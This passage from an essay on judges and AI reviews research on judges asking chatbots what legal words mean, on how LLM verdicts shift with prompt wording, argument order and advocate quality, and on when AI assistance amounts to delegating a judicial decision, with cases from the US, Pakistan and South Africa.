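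The training would also need to change. Its warning about general legal questions made sense for GPT-4, which often invented law. The best current models rarely do, so a newer course might warn more about models citing real law that doesn't apply to the case. It might also have to discourage judges from asking a capable model how to decide a case.

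## Asking AI what a law means or who should win

A judge can ask an LLM what a disputed word in a law or contract means, or which side should win. Either answer bears more directly on the decision than a summary, a list of cases or a write-up of reasons the judge has already settled on. Some judges in Pakistan typed requests like these into JudgeGPT in private. In the United States, an appeals judge has asked chatbots what words mean and published the answers.

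### A trampoline and a robbery

Kevin Newsom is a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), he considered whether a policy that covered "landscaping" applied to a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) describes how he tried dictionaries first. Defining landscaping as natural would exclude walkways and accent lights. Defining it as work that makes a place look better would exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from the house, which Newsom had once done himself and considered landscaping.

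After what he called "hours and hours (and hours)" of thought, Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT answered that it could be part of landscaping, and Google's Bard gave a similar answer. Newsom described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and printed the exchanges in an appendix. The answers did not affect the outcome, because the court based its decision on other points of law and on earlier dealings between Snell and his insurer.

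Later that year, *United States v. Deleon* raised the question of whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him had "physically restrained" him, a finding that would lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked several chatbots about the phrase, several times each, and looked for a "common core" in the answers. Their wording varied, but the definitions were broadly alike. He was again writing a concurrence, and his court's earlier decisions already settled the result. Even without those decisions, a shared definition would not have settled the case, because people can agree that restraint must be physical and still disagree about whether pointing a gun across a counter qualifies.

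*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) reports that Newsom wanted LLMs to become only "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit". He said that they learn from everyday language, take context into account, and are open to anyone and relatively transparent. The risks he listed included hallucinations, missing speech that never reaches the internet, and attempts by lawyers or litigants to manipulate the answers.

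Other judges have followed him. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a dissenting judge on the District of Columbia's highest court included ChatGPT output and cited the Snell concurrence. A colleague who wrote separately raised further concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias.

### Why ask a chatbot instead of a dictionary

Newsom is a textualist: he reads a law according to what its words ordinarily meant to reasonable people when lawmakers wrote it. Textualism is now the leading approach to statutes in American courts. It is supposed to stop judges from reading their own values into the law, but they still have to find out the ordinary meaning.

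Dictionaries leave judges a lot of choice about what a word means. In 2022, a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because of how she read the word "sanitation". She found two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought only the second could cover masks. She chose the first because it was more common in a large collection of texts. Pruss and Allen cite two later analyses by scholars who used similar methods and reached the opposite conclusion.

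Supporters of LLMs hope to narrow this choice in one of two ways. Take a sign that bans "vehicles" from a park. A judge could ask an LLM what percentage of the public would call a bicycle, an ambulance or a pushchair a vehicle. Alternatively, a researcher could use the lists of numbers (vectors) by which a language model represents words, and calculate how close "vehicle" is to "bicycle". The usual measure is cosine similarity:

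cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two vectors, **a** · **b** is their dot product, and |**a**| and |**b**| are their lengths. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the words appear in similar contexts.

The results of both methods correlated with a survey of 2,800 English speakers on what counts as a vehicle. That counts in their favour, but a method can rank a long list of objects roughly as people do and still get the disputed one wrong. Similarity scores are also weakened by opposites such as "hot" and "cold", which appear in similar contexts.

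More recent work compares LLMs with individual people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2026) uses nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies on negligence, consent and the reading of contracts. The LLMs reproduced some patterns in lay people's judgments that few people would have guessed. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that a typical person's answer is 21 to 23 points from the crowd's average. GPT-4.1 missed that average by 19.7 points and Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, by 22.9.

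On this measure, asking one of these LLMs is about as good as asking one person. But a judge who wants to know what the public thinks can ask several people. If individuals miss the crowd's average by about 22 points, the average of ten people chosen at random would typically miss by about seven, because their errors partly cancel out. Asking the same LLM ten times would help much less, because any error built into the model would recur. An error of 20 points can also change the answer, for example by turning an average of 60 out of 100 into 40.

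*Generative Gap Filling* argues that a court can measure how uncertain a model is and use that to decide when to distrust it. This would be a clear advantage over a dictionary, which doesn't show how many people would disagree with its definitions. The measurement helps only if the model is usually uncertain when it is wrong.

### Small changes to the question

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise two objections to this use of LLMs in *Generative Misinterpretation*. One is that the answers are unreliable, because small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can change them. They compare a single chatbot query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They reran examples that supporters had published and found the results brittle, with differences that would often have changed who won.

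The trampoline shows how much depends on the question. A judge could ask:

- Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?
- Is an in-ground trampoline landscaping or play equipment?
- Would a homeowner expect a landscaper to install a trampoline?

All three questions seem fair, but the second offers an alternative that the first does not mention, and the third is about what landscapers do rather than what the word means. None mentions insurance, although the dispute was about which risks an insurer had agreed to cover. Repeating one question, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, shows how much the answers vary by chance but not whether they depend on the wording.

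Changing the model can affect the answers as much as changing the wording of the prompt. Google replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued *Snell*. Newsom mentioned this but did not report asking Gemini. When Nielsen and colleagues later gave Newsom's prompts to newer Google models, even the general direction of the answers varied. Law professor Jonathan Choi found "considerable promise" in LLMs in his 2024 work on word similarity, but his 2025 paper was titled *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*.

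The second objection is that even if every model gave the same answer every time, the answer may not reflect ordinary meaning. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that a perfectly run survey of people who eat breakfast cereal could not measure the temperature of the sun. A stable prediction of text is evidence of ordinary meaning only if it matches how the relevant people use and understand the word. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert doubt that it does, because outsiders know little about the training data and because the workers whose feedback shapes the answers are often not native speakers of English.

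These two objections need different evidence. Rewording a question a thousand times can test whether the answer is stable, but only a comparison with real people's answers can show whether a stable answer is right. The vehicle survey is a start, but it covers only one word, and judges need help with words that nobody has surveyed.

Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that LLMs could match public opinion closely, but they still object. They argue that whether a ban on vehicles applies to an ambulance depends partly on what harm the ban is meant to prevent, so counting how people use the word "vehicle" can't answer the question. They also don't think letting a crowd decide is especially democratic, because voters elect a legislature to make the law, and nobody elected the people whose writing trained the model.

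This objection is to treating the meaning of a law as a matter of fact, so it applies to dictionaries too. A judge who already relies on dictionaries could reply that an LLM is no worse in principle. That reply doesn't answer the first objection, because two judges who open the same edition of a dictionary at least find the same words.

### Showing many answers instead of one

Aileen Nielsen, who also led the experiment on highlighting legal complaints, and her colleagues think part of the trouble comes from the chat window. It shows one confident answer from one model and hides that another attempt might have come out differently. A single answer can also anchor a judge's thinking, even if it is a bad one. Nielsen and her colleagues suggest that judges use a different kind of screen.

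Their example is ChainForge, a free research tool. In the trampoline case it would work roughly like this:

1. The judge types in several wordings of the question.
2. The judge chooses several models and how many answers each should give.
3. ChainForge sends every wording to every model.
4. The judge compares the answers side by side, with other software to help find patterns and oddities.
5. The judge saves the questions and answers in a dated file that anyone can open later.

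Asking four models five wordings of the question, ten times each, would give the judge 200 answers. If 190 were yes, the judge would know that the result did not depend on how the question was worded. An even split would show that an LLM cannot settle the question, which the judge could not have learned from a single chat.

The saved file would also have shown when Newsom ran his prompts in *Snell*, which Nielsen and colleagues could not determine from the published opinion. But if a tool lets a judge easily try fifty wordings, the judge can also easily find one that gives the answer they want. To prevent this, the judge could let both sides' lawyers comment on the wordings before running them, and keep every answer.

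Agreement among 190 answers may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learned from much of the same text and their answers are not independent. Nielsen and colleagues have not tested ChainForge on judges, and the highlighting experiment they cite as encouraging evidence was about reading complaints, not interpreting words. The design is a sensible way to expose unstable answers, but it is still unknown whether it makes judges less likely to follow wrong ones.

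They also expect judges to turn to AI mostly in hard cases. Newsom did so only after dictionaries had not settled the question. If they are right, judges will consult LLMs most often on the questions LLMs answer least reliably.

### A war-crimes appeal

Supporters of LLMs have asked them about more than single words. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude the files of whole cases and asked it to write the court's opinion in each. He was impressed by how well the opinions read, but the quality of the writing shows little about what drives the decision. To find that out, researchers need to change one feature of a case at a time and see whether the decision changes.

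*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) did this with 32 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision (a precedent) supported the lower court's ruling and whether the papers made the defendant seem sympathetic. Only the precedent should matter legally. The combinations made four versions of the case, with about eight judges for each.

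The defendant's character influenced the judges but the precedent did not, the opposite of what law professors had predicted. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Like the law students who had been given the case, GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

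GPT-4o thus did what judges are officially supposed to do. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning that it applied the legal rule and ignored everything else. The comparison with judges is less certain than the result for GPT-4o, because each version had eight judges and one judge changes a version's result by about 12 percentage points.

### A car crash between two states

The second experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is much better known because of its score. It compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 61 federal judges who had taken part in an earlier study. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time and the judges 52%.

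The original study, *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), gave judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is usually the home state of the people involved if they share one.

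| Court | Place of the accident | Home of the people involved | "Correct" law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

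A habit of following the older rule about the place of the accident could explain much of the judges' low score. In a 2023 summary of their study, Spamann and Klerman reported that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the older rule instead. A judge who always followed it would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota, averaging 50%, though the real judges were less consistent. Guessing between the two possible answers would also average 50%, so the low score doesn't show that the judges were guessing.

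Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, as the original study had. But passages from their paper quoted on Hacker News, a technology forum, show that they did not consider every departure a mistake. A standard such as "most significant relationship" deliberately leaves room for judgment, so a judge in South Dakota who chose the law of the place of the accident may have been exercising that judgment. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the firm rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

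The setting also favoured GPT-5. Federal judges often have clerks who work out such technical questions in a memo, but the judges in the experiment had only the papers and 50 minutes. The original study had been public for years when Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, so the model may have been trained on it. Still, choosing the applicable law is a routine part of legal work, and a tool that gets it right in every version could help catch a judge's mistake.

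Older LLMs did worse. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, matched GPT-5's perfect score, but Posner and Saran report that some other LLMs departed from the law as the judges had. Newer LLMs tend to follow legal rules more strictly, and Posner and Saran leave open whether this makes them better or worse judges.

### When departing from a rule helps

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that perfect consistency may be a weakness. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. In his view, experienced judges also consider the consequences of a ruling, fairness and their court's place in a larger system, even when their written opinions mention only the rules. An LLM learns from those opinions, so it learns an account of judging that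 leaves out these other considerations.

The accident cases show what he may have in mind. Suppose two neighbours from Nebraska drive a mile into Kansas for lunch and crash there. Under Wyoming's rule, Kansas law determines what one owes the other, although almost everything else about their dispute is connected to Nebraska. Many American states gave up the old rule because of results like this. Judges helped bring about that change by resisting the rule, which an LLM that always followed the law as it stood would not have done.

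This defence of human judges is much stronger for some departures than for others. In the war-crimes case, the judges responded to legally irrelevant details about the defendant. A less appealing defendant with the same legal argument would have had a worse chance, and the judge would probably not have explained why in the opinion. GPT-4o's insensitivity to such details looks like an advantage here. Sympathy is also not a constant feature of human judging, since Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that it affected decisions in the accident case.

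Posner also doubts that an LLM's stated reasons produced its answer. A judge's stated reasons may not have produced the decision either, but a colleague who suspects this can at least argue with the judge. In a close case, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### When one side has the better advocate

Posner and Saran's two experiments used questions to which the researchers could assign a correct answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used questions without such an answer. They came from 15 real appeals with at least one dissenting judge, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Suttle and Lillis published a first version of the study in April 2026 and extended it that summer.

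Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. Twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always written by two different advocates, and named a winner. The study included 24,000 of these trials.

Because the researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, each should win about half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as:

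p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one wins every case.

Every model was persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90%.

Low persuadability can mean that a model holds to its own view of a case or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two more tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had each model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it the same case with only an argument for the side it had ruled against.

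| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order was swapped | Answer changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

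(The last two figures for Gemini are for version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn version 3. The first three models had their higher reasoning setting.)

GPT-5 nano was the least dependable model, although it looks the most independent in the first column. Swapping the order changed its answer in more than half the cases, about as often as if it were choosing at random, and when it read only one side, it usually agreed with that side. Only the three large commercial models really resisted. Courts that want to keep confidential files on their own computers would be more likely to use open models like DeepSeek or Mistral, which did much worse on at least one test.

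Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affects all the models, but the evidence for Gemini is weak. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, so chance could explain why its answer changed in 11% of cases after a swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so it is much harder to explain by chance why its answer changed in 18% of cases.

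When the prompt included Claude's own earlier answer followed by the opposing argument, as in a conversation, Claude changed its answer in 55% of cases instead of 11%. A judge who argues with a chatbot until it changes its answer may therefore learn little from the new answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often in this setting.

### Good arguments or good style

Being persuadable is not in itself a fault, because a judge has to listen to both sides, and a lawyer who finds a point the other side missed ought to do better. It is a problem when better writing makes the same point win.

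Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that the content of an argument matters. They set an advocate model against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments ranked it last. Something in the arguments influenced the AI judges but did not matter much to the graduates. The graduates' rankings are uncertain evidence, however, because the two agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

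In the invented supermarket case, the shopper might write her own brief while the supermarket hires a large law firm. An LLM that favours the better brief would then favour the richer side. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) warns of this but adds that nobody knows whether human judges are any harder to persuade, because no one has run the same test on them. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) cite research in which the order of the evidence, and having to give an interim opinion, influenced even human judges assessing criminal cases.

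Suttle and Lillis tested models from 2025 and early 2026 as judges. No published study appears to have repeated their tests, or Posner and Saran's, on models released since. Newer models will probably be steadier, but they may be no less persuadable, because a model that understands arguments better may also respond more to good ones.

As with summaries, a judge who wants an LLM's view of a close case could ask twice, swapping the order of the briefs, and disregard the answer if it changes. Even a consistent answer may depend on which side wrote the better brief.

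## When assistance becomes delegation of the decision

In August 2026, a South African court ordered a man named Masina to return a Mercedes to Absa Bank because he was behind on his payments. Masina said he had made payments by hand that the bank never counted. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's records with the bank's ledger and found that the bank had counted them. ITWeb reports that the judge disclosed this in the judgment and added, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate."

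The judge had formal authority over the result because the judge signed the order. Effective authority belongs to the person or system that settled the result. If the judge traced each payment through the ledger and would have noticed a wrong match, the judge had effective authority too. If the judge only glanced at a neat table, ChatGPT settled the main fact in dispute. Delegation means letting another person or a system settle a question that the judge or jury has a duty to decide, even if the judge signs the result and observes every other formality.

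### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to separate assistance from delegation is to list the tasks AI may do. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee of New York's courts says that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, would let AI find contradictions in the evidence and leave the judge to decide what they mean. Such rules are easy to state, but it is hard to tell from a task's name how much it will affect the decision. For example, reconciling payments sounds like bookkeeping, but it disposed of Masina's defence.

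Another way to draw the line is by whether the judge forms a view before seeing the AI's. A judge who decides before opening the tool can't be anchored by its draft, but that first view may reflect little thought. A judge could skim the supermarket file for two minutes, write "deny", and then abandon that view after reading ten pages of AI argument. Another judge might read an AI memo first, then spend a week with the evidence and reach a decision that doesn't depend on the memo. Judges also routinely hear a view before forming their own, because the claimant's lawyer speaks first.

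A court could instead ask whether the judge can give the reasons without the draft. In the supermarket case, the judge would have to explain to the losing side, from memory, why the email about water by the freezer does or doesn't matter. A colleague could run this test in five minutes. It also fits the requirement in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that the parties and appeal courts be able to scrutinize every step in a decision. But people can learn reasons from a draft and then give them sincerely, so a judge who understands the decision well enough to pass may still not have made it.

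Time for checking is easier to measure. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for a default judgment file that averages 55 pages, or a little over four seconds a page. Nobody can check a file at that speed, so their approval means little unless a tool points them to the right page. Checking ChatGPT's work for Masina might take an hour, because each payment can be looked up in the ledger. Finding out what a summary of 5,000 pages of testimony has left out could take weeks. A court can estimate the checking time before it buys a tool, though a judge who has enough time may still not check.

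The last candidate test is whether the result would have been different without the AI. This test comes closest to capturing effective authority, and it can be defined precisely.

### Measuring influence

Let R be the AI's recommendation, D₀ the decision the judge would make without it, and D₁ the decision the judge makes after seeing it. Then:

influence = P(D₁ = R | D₀ ≠ R)

This is the share of cases in which the judge ends up agreeing with the AI, out of those in which the judge alone would have disagreed with it. It is 0 if the judge never ends up agreeing in those cases and 1 if the judge always does.

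In a hypothetical example, a judge decides 1,000 motions with advice from an AI, and each motion has a correct answer of yes or no. Alone, the judge would be right on 80% of the motions and the AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. The judge switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 25% of the cases where only the judge is right.

| Who is right to begin with | Cases | Judge switches to the AI's answer | Correct rulings in the end |
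|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | – | 720 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| Only the judge | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Neither | 20 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 128 | 888 |

When both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, so they disagree in only 260 cases. Influence is 128 divided by 260, or about 49%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88.8%, which is good for the parties as a group, but the AI changes which side wins in 128 cases, about one in eight.

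Accuracy does not measure how much the AI decided. A more discerning judge who switched in 88 of the 180 cases and none of the 80 would also reach 88.8%, but the AI's influence would be only 34%. A judge who switched in half of each group would change 130 outcomes, almost the same number as in the table, but would be right only 85% of the time. A judge who always adopted the AI's answer would decide nothing and still reach 90%, which is higher than the other three.

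An AI can also influence a judge without making the decision for her. If an AI memo mentions the email about the freezer, and the judge reads the email and changes her mind, the evidence has persuaded her. Lawyers often change judges' minds this way. One sign that a judge is still deciding for herself is that she can tell good advice from bad. The judge in the table switches far more often when the AI is right (60%) than when it is wrong (25%), which suggests that she is thinking about the advice. If the two rates were equal, she would seem more likely to be deferring to the AI.

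A judge or jury can delegate a decision to an AI even when the AI has little influence on the outcome. Suppose a judge signs a hundred AI drafts without reading them, but would have reached the same result in every case. The AI has changed no outcomes, but no judge has considered the parties' arguments.

The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows D₀ unless the judge records it before seeing the AI's output. A judge who has read a persuasive draft can't reliably say what she would have done without it. Recording a view in every case would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save, but a court could do it in a random sample of cases. It could also withhold the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and compare the two groups. The comparison would estimate the AI's average effect, but Masina still wouldn't know whether the AI changed the result in his case.

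### How judges respond to risk scores

Researchers have run such a comparison with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Most of these scores are much simpler than LLMs. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses nine factors covering a person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns its scores into a recommendation to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature.

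*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing an AI recommendation changed a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen hearings and did not see it in another 943. Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it, compared with 69.9% when the judge did not.

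These figures give a minimum for how often the recommendation changed the judge's decision. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, 30.1% of decisions differed from it. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so it must have reversed at least 5.6 of every 30.1 differing decisions, or about 19%. The true share is higher if seeing the recommendation also led the judge to decide against it in some cases, because those changes offset some of the gain in agreement. Sampling error alone could put this minimum anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

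The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The Harvard Gazette (2024) notes that a single judge held all the hearings, so the result may reflect that judge's habits as much as how judges decide in general.

A recommendation can influence judges even if it gives them no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where bail judges already had access to risk scores when a new policy took effect in June 2011. The policy added a recommendation not to require money bail when the score was low or moderate, but did not change the scores. In cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient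 decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

Albright thinks that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. A judge who releases someone against advice is responsible if that person commits a crime, but if the judge followed the advice, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) supports this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, even though the advice was no better then, and went back to normal soon afterwards.

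Elsewhere, judges often reject recommendations. In another study by the same economists, judges in a US city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). These overrides show independence, but about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they said they gave more weight to facts it did not use, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

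*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to a risk score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were gradually ceasing to think for themselves.

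Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignored their sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of them, along with probation officers and officials, and heard the tool called "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts, leaving a small box that either suggested getting more information about the defendant or read "NA". Judges also knew little about the tool, and counties had their own customs about when to order reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but the commission's own analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

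*Man and machine* concludes from research of this kind that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges do not rely on them too much. That is fair on average, though Albright found more than a modest effect. Averages can also hide differences in who benefits. Research cited by Pruss found that Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

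This evidence probably understates how much an AI-drafted ruling would influence a judge. A judge can ignore a risk score without any effort, but one who rejects a draft has to write another or ask for one. A draft also supplies reasons for the decision, which a judge who follows a score still has to find.

### The law-clerk comparison

Defenders of AI drafting often point out that judges have always had help from clerks, but clerks also influence decisions. In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) estimated the politics of US Supreme Court clerks from their donations and used the timing of clerk hiring to separate the clerks' influence from the justices' own leanings. They found that clerks had a modest influence on votes overall, but a substantial one in cases that were close, high-profile or legally significant.

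Bonica and colleagues interpret clerks' influence on justices as persuasion, not delegation. That seems right, since a justice who wanted to delegate work would presumably start with minor cases. If a clerk may persuade a judge in a close case, it is hard to see why a good argument would be illegitimate because an LLM wrote it.

The comparison is weaker in how the persuasion happens. A clerk can object to how the judge has put the question. Judge Schlegel, who recommends treating AI like a first-year clerk, describes this limit in *The tool followed my instructions*. He writes that the tool "stayed inside the frame I gave it", while an experienced clerk can see "the question behind the question". He prefers a tool that keeps to its instructions because it won't take over the judge's role. But if the judge has misunderstood the case, such a tool will help write text that repeats the misunderstanding.

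Clerks also work slowly, which limits how much a judge can delegate to them. A judge has plenty of time to read each draft when a clerk takes three days to write it, but not when a tool writes twenty in a morning. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) expects AI to make opinions easier to produce but less deliberative. Judges also choose their clerks, usually after an interview, and have some idea of their views, but they don't choose the leanings of a model that their court has bought.

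Judges' long use of clerks therefore shows that influence alone is no reason to reject AI. It doesn't justify every use of AI, because a judge can also delegate the decision to a clerk, which is unacceptable, by signing the clerk's draft without reading it.

### *FJL v TGO*

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) began as a dispute over school fees. A wealthy divorced father wanted to move two of his children to a cheaper school, and their mother wanted them to stay. An acting judge, who sits temporarily, ruled for the mother and then ordered that his ruling take effect while the father tried to appeal. His second judgment gave the wrong references for real cases and combined quotations from different ones. It also repeatedly cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that does not exist.

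On 31 July 2026 three appeal judges upheld the order. Two of them thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately that an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* case. She made no finding, partly because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

Opperman reviewed guidance and cases from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, and distinguished AI that helps a judge from AI that acts as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". AI may summarise, research, edit, do administrative work and help with drafting, as long as the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment. Opperman found no reported case from those countries in which a judge had expressly handed the reasoning or the outcome to generative AI. If it had been possible to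 conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have found a breach of section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court.

That statement does not bind other courts, because the outcome of the case did not depend on it. *The right to a human judge*, a commentary by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes it as apparently the country's first judicial statement that a decision by machine would be unconstitutional.

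The phrase "verifier of last instance" covers a case that a list of tasks could easily miss. If an AI tool makes the last check on an AI draft, even just to check citations, no person has verified anything. The rest of the distinction between assistance and delegation is clear only at the extremes. Webber Wentzel asks whether assistance ends with the research memo or the first draft, and suggests that a judgment is machine-made when the judge relies so heavily on AI that the real consideration happened outside "a judicial mind". This test is close to asking whether the judge could give the reasons unaided.

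A litigant could hardly ever prove that a judge had delegated the decision to AI. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless strong evidence shows otherwise. A fictitious case cited in a judgment proves that nobody checked the citation, but not who made the decision. The acting judge may have made up his own mind about the children and then used AI only to find supporting authorities. AI could also produce an entire judgment, including the decision, without making a mistake.

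The case also shows a limit of the influence measure. Opperman reconsidered the dispute using real law and reached the same result, so whatever caused the errors may not have affected the outcome. If AI had decided the case, the measure would then not reflect the harm to the father, who would have received the correct order without the hearing the constitution promises him.

### Why a person should decide, and what it costs

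One of the main arguments for human judges is that people have a right to a hearing. Webber Wentzel quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held in another case that a duty of "proper consideration" is part of a fair hearing. On this view, the losing side is owed both the right answer and a hearing from someone who actually listened and had the power to decide in their favour.

A related argument for leaving the decision to judges is that they can be held accountable. They take an oath, sign their reasons and may face discipline, and none of these measures would work on a program. But a human signature may not be enough to preserve accountability. If Albright is right about blame, a recommendation lets judges feel less responsible for decisions that are still formally theirs.

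Sonali Chakravarti, a political scientist who studies juries, argues on grounds of moral responsibility that jurors should feel the weight of possibly punishing an innocent person, and that doubt is part of their work. A program can report how uncertain it is, but jurors have to ask what kind of doubt they have and whether they need to talk more or acquit. Where a verdict must be unanimous, all twelve jurors share responsibility for it. No experiment could settle this argument, because it is about what judgment ought to involve. It has more force in a murder trial than in a dispute about a parking fine.

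In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated proceedings before the human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. Their doubts seemed to be more about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough than about whether the parties could have their say. Public resistance to AI judges may therefore weaken as AI improves. However, the cases were imaginary, and the experiments compared human judges with AI judges, not judges working alone with judges using AI.

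But some people, such as those caught in Pakistan's backlog, are still waiting for a decision. A right to be heard by a human judge is worth much less to someone who has to wait five years for the hearing. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* argues that people who end up in court don't want judges or lawyers but "only want their problems solved", and cites a Gallup poll in which Americans' confidence in their judicial system fell to a record low of 35%. The poll doesn't show that slow decisions caused the decline, or that people would have more confidence in a machine.

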